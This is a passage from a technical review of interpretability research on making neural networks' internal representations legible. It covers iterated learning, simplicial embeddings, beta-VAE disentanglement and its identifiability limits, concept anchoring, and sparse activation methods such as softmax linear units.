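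Shared conventions made the code easier for newcomers to learn. As Toquebiau and colleagues strengthened imitation, the average number of games a new listener needed to reach 95% success fell from about 10,000 to under 5,000, partly because there were fewer symbols to learn.

These conventions could not have been compositional, because each message was a single symbol with no parts to combine. To find out what the symbols meant, Toquebiau and colleagues compared them with labels for the faces. One symbol tended to go with faces that were smiling, young and blond, and another with older, grey-haired men. These associations give a person a rough dictionary. But each symbol covers several attributes, and the choice of symbol also depends on the other faces in the set, so someone who knows the dictionary could still have trouble predicting what an agent will say.

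### Sharing an internal representation

Tieleman and colleagues applied population training directly to hidden representations. They used autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Normally, one encoder trains with one decoder. Here, they trained up to 32 of each on handwritten digits, and up to eight of each on small photographs of 100 kinds of things, with a new random pairing at every step.

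On the digits, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder had produced a representation fell from 84% with two encoders to 9% with 16, close to the 6% expected from guessing. On the photographs, its accuracy was 100% whatever the size of the population, so the encoders had not converged on one code and the decoders could treat each encoder differently. Tieleman and colleagues therefore added a penalty that made the encoders harder to tell apart.

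A linear classifier could identify the digit or the kind of thing pictured slightly more accurately from the populations' representations than from those of separately trained autoencoders. On the photographs, adding members beyond two to four brought no further gain. The similarities between concepts also became closer to those in human descriptions, which list attributes such as whiskers or a seat, but the populations rebuilt the pictures less accurately. Losing some detail may be acceptable if what remains is closer to the categories people use, but the improvements were small.

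These measures also don't show that individual neurons became readable. The argument about c + s and c − s from the first section extends to a whole population. If every encoder rotates its list of numbers in the same way and every decoder first reverses the rotation, each pair rebuilds the same picture as before. A linear classifier can also undo the rotation, and the rotation leaves the similarities between concepts unchanged, so both of Tieleman and colleagues' measures would give the same result whether individual neurons were readable or mixed several features together.

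The pressure also acts only on the layer that the agents share. The partners in all these experiments were other networks, so a code only had to be learnable by networks, not by a person trying to read it.

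## Resets and distillation applied to a network's own representations

A researcher can apply iterated learning inside an ordinary network by cutting it in two at a hidden layer. The layers below the cut act as the speaker because they receive the input. Their activations at the cut are the message, and the layers above act as the listener because they must produce the answer from that message. The researcher can reset the lower layers and train them to reproduce the activations they produced before the reset.

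Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, applied resets and distillation to networks that process pictures and molecules. In the 2020 work on the signalling game with 64 objects, also led by Yi Ren, the agents sent each other letters. A hidden layer normally passes continuous numbers instead, and this difference turned out to be important.

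### A hidden layer that works like a string of letters

To make the hidden layer more like a message, Ren and colleagues used a simplicial embedding. This layer divides its units into groups and applies a function called softmax to each group separately:

output of unit j = e^(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/τ)

Here zⱼ is the input to unit j, and the sum runs over the units in its group. The outputs in a group are positive and add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how evenly the units share this total. If three units receive 2, 1 and 0, their outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when τ is 1, and 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero when τ is 0.25. At a low temperature, each group works much like one position in a message, and the unit with the highest output is like the letter in that position. Unlike letters, these outputs change smoothly with the weights, so the network can learn by ordinary gradient descent.

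Each generation starts with a new lower part. For every training picture, one letter is drawn at random from each group, using the old lower part's outputs as probabilities, and the new lower part learns to predict these letters. Ren and colleagues then attach a new upper part and train both parts on the task. The copying favours what is easy to learn, and training on the task keeps the layer from losing information needed for the answers.

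Drawing the letters at random makes the copying selective. If the old network gives one letter a probability of 0.98, its successor sees that letter almost every time the picture comes up. If the old network divides the probability evenly among three letters, the target keeps changing and the successor learns little from it. Ren and colleagues argue that a network tends to give higher probabilities to letters that follow a general rule, so its successor is more likely to learn them. They found that new networks learned the high-probability letters faster, and that results on new combinations were much worse when the old network always supplied its most likely letter. Both findings suggest that the old network's probabilities affect what its successor learns, but they are weaker evidence that the high-probability letters are the ones that follow a rule.

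### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Ren and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a compositional layer, which is that a typical compositional code has much lower Kolmogorov complexity than a typical holistic one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a code is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose three factors with three values each form 27 combinations, and a layer with three groups of three units can send 27 messages. There are 27!, or about 10²⁸, ways to give each combination its own message, and specifying one of them takes about 93 bits. Only 3! × (3!)³ = 1,296 of them are compositional, so specifying one of those takes only about 10 bits.

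The next step is to show that relearning favours short descriptions. Ren and colleagues studied a simple learner whose predictions are a sum of fixed patterns, and trained each generation on the previous one's predictions. Every generation multiplies the strength of a pattern by

d / (d + c)

where d is larger for patterns that the learner represents easily, and c is larger when the learner fits its data more loosely. If c is always 1, a pattern with d = 10 keeps 62% of its strength after five generations, and one with d = 1 keeps 3%. The predictions come to depend on fewer and fewer patterns. With too many generations almost nothing is left, so the cycle also needs training on the task.

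The first step of the argument counts the bits needed to describe a code in terms of the factors, but the network receives pixels, and the patterns it learns easily may not correspond to those factors. So the argument gives a reason to expect a simpler hidden layer, but not necessarily one whose parts match human concepts.

### What happened to the hidden layer

Ren and colleagues tested this on three image datasets with known factors, including 3dShapes, which Elberg and colleagues call Shapes3D. For each image, the network had to predict a weighted sum of four factors, such as floor colour and object size. The table shows the error on new combinations of factors, in thousandths and averaged over four runs, when the training set contained half of all combinations.

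| Training | 3dShapes | MPI3D | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.9 | 62.0 | 7.9 |
| Relearning only | 7.5 | 57.3 | 3.7 |
| Simplicial layer only | 5.2 | 57.7 | 7.7 |
| Both | 1.3 | 40.3 | 2.5 |

The combined method did best on every collection. It still helped on 3dShapes when only 2% of the combinations were in the training set, though its error was then over 170 times as large. Ren and colleagues conclude that neither change helps without the other, but relearning alone halved the error on dSprites. The combined method had slightly higher final error on the training pictures than an ordinary network, and it needs extra training because each generation partly starts again.

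They also measured the topographic similarity between the factors and the hidden layer on 3dShapes. With the simplicial layer alone, it levelled off after about 200 passes through the data and then slowly fell. When relearning was added, it kept rising and reached a clearly higher level. The task did not require this result, since a layer that carried only the weighted sum would have been enough. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that relearning can change a network's internals and not only its messages. But higher topographic similarity does not show that each group stands for one factor, or that changing a group would have a predictable effect.

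The method also helped with molecules, where nobody knows the true factors. In one test, networks predicted the results of 128 laboratory assays. The simplicial layer raised the average precision of one type of network from 22.1% to 25.9%, and adding relearning raised it to 27.2%, so most of the gain came from the layer.

Ren and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect ten chemical structures, such as benzene rings, from the hidden layers' activations. They scored the classifiers on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

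| Trained to predict | Ordinary network | Simplicial layer | Layer and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a molecule inhibits HIV | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 128 assay results | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

An ordinary network trained on the 128 assays scored higher than the best network trained on HIV alone. The larger dataset does not fully explain the difference, since the ordinary network still scored 0.90 with a tenth of the data. It scored 0.83 when it had only one of the 128 assays to predict. A more varied task therefore made chemical structures easier to detect than relearning did. These scores do not measure whether the networks used the information.

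### Relearning the programs inside a question-answering system

Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, applied relearning to a system that answers questions about pictures. One part of the system translates the question into a program, a sequence of symbols that serves as the system's internal message. Another part uses the program to connect small networks called modules, which process the picture. For "Is a triangle blue?", a sensible program might find the triangles, find the blue things and check whether they overlap.

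When a network that writes programs learns together with the modules that run them, the two often settle on programs that work for the training questions but do not reuse modules consistently. Vani and colleagues therefore trained new program-writing networks briefly on their predecessors' programs, then trained new modules to work with these networks. They also supplied a few correct programs written by people.

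The first test used simple pictures of shapes. The system trained on seven forms of question and was then tested on five others. With 20 correct programs, relearning raised accuracy on the new forms from 61% to 86%, although the three runs varied a lot. With 135 correct programs, accuracy rose from 69% to 97%. With an older module design, the gains were only two or three percentage points.

The share of generated programs that exactly matched the correct ones also rose steadily. Without relearning, the system answered all the training questions correctly within 5,000 steps, but its programs did not show the same improvement.

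Vani and colleagues then moved to CLEVR, a dataset with about 700,000 training questions, and supplied only 100 correct programs. Even with correct programs for every question, the modules took more than a day on one graphics processor to reach 95% accuracy. Resetting them each time would have taken too long, so the researchers reset only the program writer. Averaged over seven kinds of new question, accuracy rose from 57% to 68% with one type of module and from 60% to 70% with another. Accuracy fell on one of the seven kinds, but the runs varied too much to say whether relearning caused this.

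Matching a human-written program is a stronger sign of legibility than topographic similarity, because a person can read the program's steps. A match does not prove that each module does the job its symbol suggests, but success on new questions is indirect evidence that it does, since the modules must work in new combinations.

The correct programs also connected the code to human terms, which nothing in the signalling games did. Relearning helped extend a human code from 100 examples to hundreds of thousands of questions, but Vani and colleagues found that learning sensible programs without any examples was still infeasible.

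### Resetting half of a vision-language model

*Iterated Learning Improves Compositionality in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests resets on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. Models like CLIP often fail to distinguish "a girl in white facing a man in black" from "a girl in black facing a man in white".

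Zheng and colleagues first gave the two networks a shared codebook of 16,384 codes, each a list of 512 numbers. The picture network scores each code by how well it matches the part of the picture it fits best. A function called sparsemax then sets most of the scores to zero, and the picture's representation is the weighted sum of the remaining codes. The text network does the same with words.

At regular intervals, Zheng and colleagues replaced the text network with a new one. The new network briefly learned from the old one while the codebook stayed fixed, because changing the text network and the codebook at once made training unstable. Then the text network, the picture network and the codebook trained together as usual. Resetting the picture network as well only slowed training, and they suspect this is because it also has to relearn basic visual features.

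The table compares models with and without resets. The first score is the average over ten tests of whether a model can distinguish captions or pictures that combine things differently. The second is the average accuracy, over 18 image collections, at recognising what is in a picture.

| Training data and model | Combination tests | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million pictures, codebook only | 31.2% | 24.4% |
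| 3 million pictures, codebook and resets | 34.4% | 24.2% |
| 12 million pictures, ordinary CLIP | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| 12 million pictures, codebook only | 36.1% | 38.8% |
| 12 million pictures, codebook and resets | 38.0% | 38.5% |

The resets improved the combination scores and barely hurt recognition. According to Zheng and colleagues, they also did not lengthen training. But the gains were uneven. On a test that swaps parts of a caption, as in the example of the girl and the man, resets lowered the score from 54.9% to 54.5% with the smaller training set and raised it from 59.5% to 62.9% with the larger one. A rival method that trains directly on captions with swapped words scored 60.1% and 67.2%, respectively.

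These scores measure accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also looked at the five pictures that best matched each code to see whether the codes meant anything, and found concepts they call "(somewhat) interpretable". They named the codes by hand and checked them on other pictures. For a picture with a horse and a tent, the model gave extra weight to the codes named "horse" and "tent". This is encouraging, because someone who knew the names could have predicted which codes would be active. But we can't tell from such examples how much of the clarity came from the resets, since a sparse codebook might produce similar codes without them.

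### When relearning helps in theory

In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically what relearning does to networks without nonlinear activation functions such as ReLU. Such a network's mapping is a sum of patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a certain strength. Jarvis and colleagues trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs and stopped before it had fully learned all the patterns.

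In a network with no hidden layer, all the patterns start growing at the same time. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the patterns also reach the same fraction of their final strength at the same time. If each generation stops training at 80%, every pattern has 80% of its original strength after one generation and 33% after five. Relearning therefore gradually erases the whole language without making it more regular.

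With one hidden layer, strong patterns grow first. For the same kind of inputs, a pattern's strength after training for time t is

a / (1 + (a/s₀ − 1) e^(−2at))

where a is its strength in the training data and s₀ its small initial strength. Take one pattern with strength 1 and another with 0.5, set s₀ to 0.001, and stop each generation at t = 8. The strong pattern stays above 0.999 for five generations. The weak one falls from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.30, 0.08, 0.004 and 0.001. The decline accelerates because a weaker pattern is also slower to learn.

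Stopping a single generation early would not have the same effect, because by the time the strong pattern reaches 99% of its full strength, the weak one has already reached 39%. Jarvis and colleagues proved that removing only the unwanted patterns generally takes several generations.

They then studied objects with shared features, such as colour and shape, and features unique to one object, such as a personal name. The pattern linking the shared features was always the strongest, so relearning could remove the other patterns and keep that one. The final outputs were regular, but the positions that had held unique names now held mixtures of the shared features.

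Relearning also could not make the network ignore unique features in its input, because it changes only the outputs that the next generation learns from. The network still relied heavily on these features unless there were very many objects. The regular pattern also has to be present from the start, since nothing in the model creates new signals.

The theory also helps explain why Ren and colleagues needed the simplicial layer. Rotating a hidden layer so that its neurons mix colour and shape does not change the strength of any pattern that a linear network learns when it copies the layer, so relearning does not tend to separate colour from shape. Softmax treats each group of units separately, so rotating the layer changes the result. Relearning can therefore favour some arrangements over others, though not necessarily the ones people find natural.

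### Copying without a special layer

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or hidden representations of another, the teacher. Most of the methods above combine it with other steps, so their results do not show what distillation alone does to a student's internals.

There is little theoretical reason to expect much improvement in legibility. Training a student only on the teacher's answers constrains its hidden layers no more than training on ordinary labels does. If the student is instead trained to copy the teacher's hidden layer, it will copy any tangle in that layer. Stopping early may remove weak patterns, but it probably won't separate the strong ones.

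The relearning-only networks in Ren and colleagues' experiments come close to a direct test, because each new network copied its predecessor's continuous hidden layer. On 3dShapes, this did not raise topographic similarity above that of an ordinary network. However, for continuous layers, Ren and colleagues measured distance by the angle between two lists of activations. Rotating the activations does not change these angles, so the measure, like those of Tieleman and colleagues, could not show whether single neurons had become readable.

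*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) proposes a form of distillation that gives students better training targets. It evaluates the method by the student's accuracy, how well the student's confidence matches that accuracy, and how well the method tolerates wrong labels. All three concern the student's answers, which could improve without its hidden layers becoming more legible.

### What repeated copying loses

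Language models that train on text from earlier models form a similar chain, and their output tends to become less varied and eventually degenerate, which researchers call model collapse. In Jarvis and colleagues' theory, the chain can instead settle on a stable, structured set of data, but they caution that the theory leaves out much of what real models do.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the next was a fresh copy of the original model fine-tuned on those passages. Guo and colleagues measured how compositional the text was using a form of topographic similarity that compares who did what to whom in each sentence with the sentence's grammatical structure.

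| Training text for LLaMA-2 | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Best 70% of passages | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The score rose at first and then fell well below its starting point. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not prevent the fall, and the score ended at 0.33. The second row shows the result when another model chose the passages that were most coherent and most useful for answering questions and writing summaries. This selection has the same role as the communication game in the human chains, or task training in Ren and colleagues' cycle.

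The score may have risen early because the first generations removed noise from the original text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started another chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, so this is fairly weak evidence against the explanation.

The losses were much larger for rare forms. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 grammatical constructions by frequency and measured how varied their use remained. After ten generations without selection, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original variety and the most common quarter 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence structures lasted almost nine. Uncommon irregular verbs became regular early, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, but "went"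 mostly survived.

Selecting the best passages reduced these losses but did not prevent them. Irregular verb forms declined by 15%, compared with 43% when the models trained on all the passages.

Guo and colleagues studied the text rather than the models' internals, so their results do not show whether the networks became easier to read. But they do suggest a risk in using relearning for that purpose. Networks are more likely to store rare features in superposition than common ones, and the rare features may also be the first to disappear when one network learns from another. Relearning might then reduce the overlap between features partly by removing some of the rare ones.

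## Penalties meant to separate the factors behind images

Relearning strengthens whatever regularities are easy for a network to learn, and these may not match colour, size or any other factor that a person would name. Researchers who work with images have tried a more direct approach. They add a penalty to the loss that grows when the network's internal representation mixes these factors together.

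These penalties are meant to produce a disentangled representation, in which each internal variable responds to only one of the factors behind the data. For pictures of a coloured shape, one variable would track the colour, another the size and another the horizontal position. A person could then enlarge the shape by changing a single number. The layer containing these variables would be legible in the full sense, although the layers before and after it could still be hard to interpret.

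### The beta-VAE

The best-known penalty comes from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. Their model is a variational autoencoder (VAE) with one extra setting. Unlike the encoders in the population experiments, a VAE's encoder gives each variable a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training maximises

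E[log p(x | z)] − β × D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the picture and z is the list of variables. The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the picture. In the second term, q(z | x) is the distribution over z that the encoder gives for this picture, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution in which the variables are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z | x) is from p(z). With β = 1, this is the objective of an ordinary VAE.

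Each variable adds ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) to the divergence. A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture adds nothing, but it also carries no information about the picture to the decoder. More precise information increases the divergence. If μ is 1, for example, the variable adds 0.82 when σ is 0.5 and 2.31 when σ is 0.1.

This is why a large β blurs the pictures. Suppose that recording a small shape's tilt adds 5 to the first term and 2 to the penalty before it is multiplied by β. With β = 1, recording the tilt raises the objective by 3. With β = 4, it lowers the objective by 3, so the best model leaves the tilt out, and the decoder draws something like an average of all the tilts. Higgins and colleagues found that raising β could blur the pictures and lose factors that change only a few pixels.

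Averaged over all pictures, the divergence is the sum of three quantities: the information the variables carry about the picture, the statistical dependence among the variables, and each variable's own departure from the bell curve. A larger β increases the penalty on all three. Penalising dependence favours independent variables, while penalising information causes the blur. Later methods such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put extra weight only on dependence.

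Higgins and colleagues tested their model on 737,280 small pictures of a heart, an oval or a square in different positions, sizes and rotations, a collection now called dSprites. To score a model, they took pairs of pictures that shared one factor and differed randomly in the others, and measured how much each of the model's variables differed within the pairs. A simple classifier then predicted the shared factor from these differences, with 99% accuracy for β = 4 and 62% for an ordinary VAE. When they changed the variables one at a time, two moved the shape in the decoder's pictures, one resized it and two rotated it.

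When β was too large, the variables became entangled again, because a model without enough capacity to represent every factor separately has to combine several. Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing β with the help of some labels or by looking at the pictures. Either way, a person supplies information about the intended factors.

### Why independence does not identify the factors

Higgins and colleagues were aware that independent variables need not match the factors behind the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can close this gap from the pictures alone without further assumptions. The argument has four steps:

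1. Suppose z is a list of two or more independent factors, and a function g turns it into a picture, x = g(z).
2. There are infinitely many reversible functions f that mix the factors so thoroughly that every new variable depends on every old one, yet leave their joint distribution unchanged.
3. Take the mixed variables f(z), and a second picture-maker that first undoes f and then applies g. It produces the same pictures with the same frequencies.
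4. A method that sees only pictures receives the same data either way, so it cannot tell which list of variables was the real one. If its representation is disentangled for z, it is entangled for f(z).

Rotation gives the simplest example. Let z₁ stand for colour and z₂ for size, and suppose they are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Rotating them by an angle θ gives

u = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ, v = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

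The variance of each new variable is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so u and v are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. At 45°, they are the sum and difference of colour and size, divided by √2. Increasing the colour by 1 changes both variables by about 0.71. This is the tangled network from the first section, and a penalty on dependence cannot distinguish it from the untangled one because the dependence is zero in both.

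Other distributions have the same problem. If colour and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their possible values form a square, and a simple rotation would be detectable because it turns the square into a diamond. But one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and then squeeze the results back into the square, which mixes the factors without changing their distribution.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

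A theorem about all possible data might not matter much for the images researchers use. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six penalty strengths per method, and 50 random seeds for each combination.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. The seed therefore mattered about as much as the choice of method, and in many cases a lucky run with a poor penalty strength beat an unlucky run with a good one.

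Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the lucky runs. Locatello and colleagues also tried reusing settings that had worked before. Applying the best settings from one seed to another seed on the same collection produced a model that matched or beat a randomly chosen one 81% of the time. This fell to 59% on a different collection, and to 55% when the disentanglement measure also changed.

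The penalties act on the random draws that the decoder receives, whereas researchers usually read the means of the distributions they come from. Stronger penalties made the draws less correlated, but with most methods they made the means more correlated.

All the methods used the same network design, and the image collections were simple, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The scores are also imperfect. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that different measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

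### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all data, but a particular network may still succeed on particular pictures, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. A network's design and training give it inductive biases, which make some arrangements easier to reach than others. An unsupervised penalty can succeed when these biases happen to suit the data, but someone without labels cannot confirm that they do. Agreement between runs would not be enough to confirm it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats consistency across runs and alignment with the true factors as separate properties, and alignment requires extra assumptions about the data.

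*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) examines one bias that helps the beta-VAE. The beta-VAE's encoder adds noise to each variable separately, which pushes the variables towards changing the picture in orthogonal directions. Two changes are orthogonal if their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero.

In a picture with only two pixels, whose values are 3z₁ and z₂, changing z₁ affects only the first pixel and changing z₂ only the second, so the effects are orthogonal. After the 45° rotation, increasing u by 1 changes the pixels by 3/√2 and 1/√2, and increasing v by 1 changes them by −3/√2 and 1/√2. Multiplying the two changes for each pixel and adding the products gives −4 instead of zero, so the effects are no longer orthogonal, which reveals the rotation. If the first pixel were z₁ instead of 3z₁, the products would add up to zero and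 the rotation could not be detected this way.

Orthogonality alone is therefore not enough. Simon and colleagues proved that the pictures determine the factors, apart from their order and the scale used for each, if the effects are orthogonal, the factors have limited ranges, every combination of values can occur, and some technical conditions hold. They trained 720 models on artificial data built to fit the theory. Models with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while models without it consistently failed to recover them.

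Simon and colleagues also removed this bias from a beta-VAE by giving it a more flexible kind of noise, while keeping the pressure for independence. The table shows the average and spread over ten seeds. The information gap compares how much the two most informative variables reveal about each factor, and is 1 if one variable reveals everything and the other nothing.

| Pictures and measure | Beta-VAE | Flexible noise |
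|---|---|---|
| dSprites, score from Higgins and colleagues | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| dSprites, information gap | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Shapes3D, score from Higgins and colleagues | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.06 |
| Shapes3D, information gap | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

All four scores fell, which is good evidence that independence alone did not explain the earlier results. But the ordinary beta-VAE was also unreliable. On Shapes3D it was almost perfect on one measure and poor on the other, and its information gap varied widely between seeds. The gap is a harsh measure, though, because it is close to zero when two variables share a factor, as the two rotation variables did in the 2017 model.

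Simon and colleagues' proof is compatible with the impossibility result, though they present it as a challenge, because it assumes something about how the pictures arise. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) takes a similar approach with different assumptions about how factors act. Such assumptions can fail even for very simple pictures. When an oval is tilted at 45°, moving it right and moving it up change many of the same edge pixels, so the effects of horizontal and vertical position are not orthogonal. Simon and colleagues say that enforcing orthogonality efficiently in large models is an open problem.

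### A few labels, or pairs of pictures

Labels distinguish colour from a mixture of colour and size, and a few may be enough. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four collections. They labelled only 100 or 1,000 pictures with their factor values, and 100 is about 0.01% of the dSprites collection.

One option was to train without labels and then use the labels to pick the best model, which worked well even with 100 labelled pictures. The other was to add a term to the loss that tied each variable to an assigned factor. With 100 labelled pictures, the second option did better than the first in 70.5% of comparisons. That fell to 67.5% when a tenth of the labels were random, 64.8% when the labels were coarse, and 50% when they covered only two of the factors. Networks trained on the labels alone did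 worse on the one dataset for which the paper shows this comparison, so the original penalties and the unlabelled pictures still helped there.

Pairs of pictures that share a factor can replace labels. Suppose two pictures have the same colour but differ in size. In a disentangled representation, only one variable differs between them, but after the 45° rotation both do. A training procedure designed to keep some variables the same within each pair can therefore rule out the rotation, even if the shared factor is not labelled.

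In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that pairs of pictures that share some factors can identify the factors if the number of changed factors is known and the combinations of shared factors vary enough. In their practical version, the model estimates which variables are unchanged by checking where the encoder's outputs for the two pictures differ least, then averages those variables across the pair. They compared 6,000 models trained with pairs or similar grouping information against 9,000 trained without it.

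The models that used pairs were clearly more disentangled, and the researchers could select good ones by their reconstruction error, without labels. Most did best with β = 1, which means without the beta-VAE's extra penalty. The method worked better when fewer factors changed within a pair. Neighbouring video frames could supply such pairs, but the researchers built theirs from known factors.

The kind of pair also matters. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) considers pairs chosen for one factor. If the pictures share that factor, training can ensure that the factor stays fixed whenever its variable does. If they differ only in that factor, training can ensure that changing the variable affects nothing else. Predicting the result of changing a variable requires both properties.

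### Discrete codes

Rotation is less of a problem if each variable can take only a few values. Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, attribute this to the grid that such values form. If colour and size each take the five integer values from −2 to 2, their sum and difference each take nine, from −4 to 4, so the rotated version does not fit into two variables with five values each. The simplicial layer in the previous section gets its preferred directions in a similar way.

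A grid of codes can still mix the factors. With 25 combinations of colour and size and 25 codes, a network could assign the codes arbitrarily, as in the holistic languages. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, therefore combined a small set of learned values for each variable with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They reasoned that the simplest mapping between codes and pictures is probably close to the true one. Their tests showed that the model needed both the separate sets of values and the weight decay.

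On Shapes3D, this model scored 0.99 out of 1 for whether each variable responded to a single factor, without making the rebuilt pictures worse. It scored lower than β-TCVAE, 0.53 against 0.62, for whether each factor was confined to a single variable. A person could therefore tell which factor each variable represented, but might have to change several variables to change one factor. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports that combining discrete codes with a penalty on dependence improves disentanglement further. These collections suit the method well because their factors take a limited number of values and combine freely.

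### Fixing a concept in place

Someone who cares about only a few concepts does not need to separate every factor. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, chose a direction for one concept before training began. Their small autoencoders compressed colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five variables and scaled each resulting list to length 1. For colours labelled "red", they added the penalty

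1 − z · v

where z is the scaled list and v is the chosen direction. The penalty is zero when the two line up. Another term kept different colours apart. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples (0.09%) carried the label, and the labels were noisy. All 60 runs of each design produced the intended arrangement, a sharp contrast with the influence of random seeds in the unsupervised experiments.

Fraser and Wielopolski then removed the red component from the activations. In the model they selected because it had the best results, the error on pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 they had predicted for a grey output. The errors on lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white did not change. Across all the runs, a colour's similarity to red explained 95% of the variation in how much the removal damaged it. This is strong evidence of legibility by the report's definition, because the researchers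 knew where the concept was and could predict the effect of removing it.

Permanently deleting the weights for that direction also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because the model had used the same variable for both. A second design pushed all other colours away from the red variable during training. Deleting the weights then raised the error on red to 0.34 and left cyan intact, but the results varied more between runs.

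Colours are an easy case because they have only three dimensions and an obvious measure of similarity. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, an earlier post on this work, warns that labels for a concept like deception would be more subjective, and that it is unknown how much the method would reduce a model's capability. A later section describes a language model trained with concept labels on a much larger scale. Fraser and Wielopolski had not tested anchoring on transformers, the networks behind most language models, where information might bypass the anchored layer through connections that skip over it.

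## Making neurons fire sparsely

The penalties on image models separated a handful of factors that researchers already knew about. A language model probably represents far more features than anyone could list. Several teams have therefore tried letting only a few neurons be active at a time, which doesn't require a list of features.

Most of them applied it to a language model's feedforward layers, which have the same form as the small network in the first section.

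### Why limiting activity should reduce overlap

A network in superposition stores a feature as a direction across several neurons, so a single feature activates several neurons. If only a few neurons can be active at once, the network does better when each feature uses just one.

A common way to impose this is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute activations, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss. In the first section, the tidy network's neurons hold colour and shape, and the tangled network's neurons hold (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2. If only the colour is present, with c = 1, the tidy activations are 1 and 0, and the tangled ones are both 0.71, so the penalty is λ for the tidy network and 1.41λ for the tangled one. If both features are present, the penalty is 2λ for the tidy network and still 1.41λ for the tangled one. The penalty is therefore lower on average for the tidy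 network only when the features seldom occur together. If they occur independently and equally often, each has to be present less than about 59% of the time.

An L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that it doesn't set to zero. Suppose the ideal activation is a ≥ 0, and using h instead causes an error of (a − h)². With a penalty of λ|h|, the best choice is h = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.2, an activation of 1 shrinks to 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 becomes 0.

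A top-k rule avoids the shrinkage by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes both methods for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to represent a finished model's activations using a few of many possible features. But the top-k rule allows a simple input as many active neurons as a complicated one.

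### Softmax linear units

Another option is to change the function that the neurons apply. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this at the AI company Anthropic. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, the same function that the simplicial layer used:

output of neuron j = xⱼ × e^(xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(xₖ)

If four neurons receive 4, 1, 4 and 1, they output 1.91, 0.02, 1.91 and 0.02, so the large values almost eliminate the small ones.

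Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models with it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalisation layer, which subtracts the average activation from each neuron's activation and divides the result by the standard deviation. With this layer, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

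To compare legibility, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

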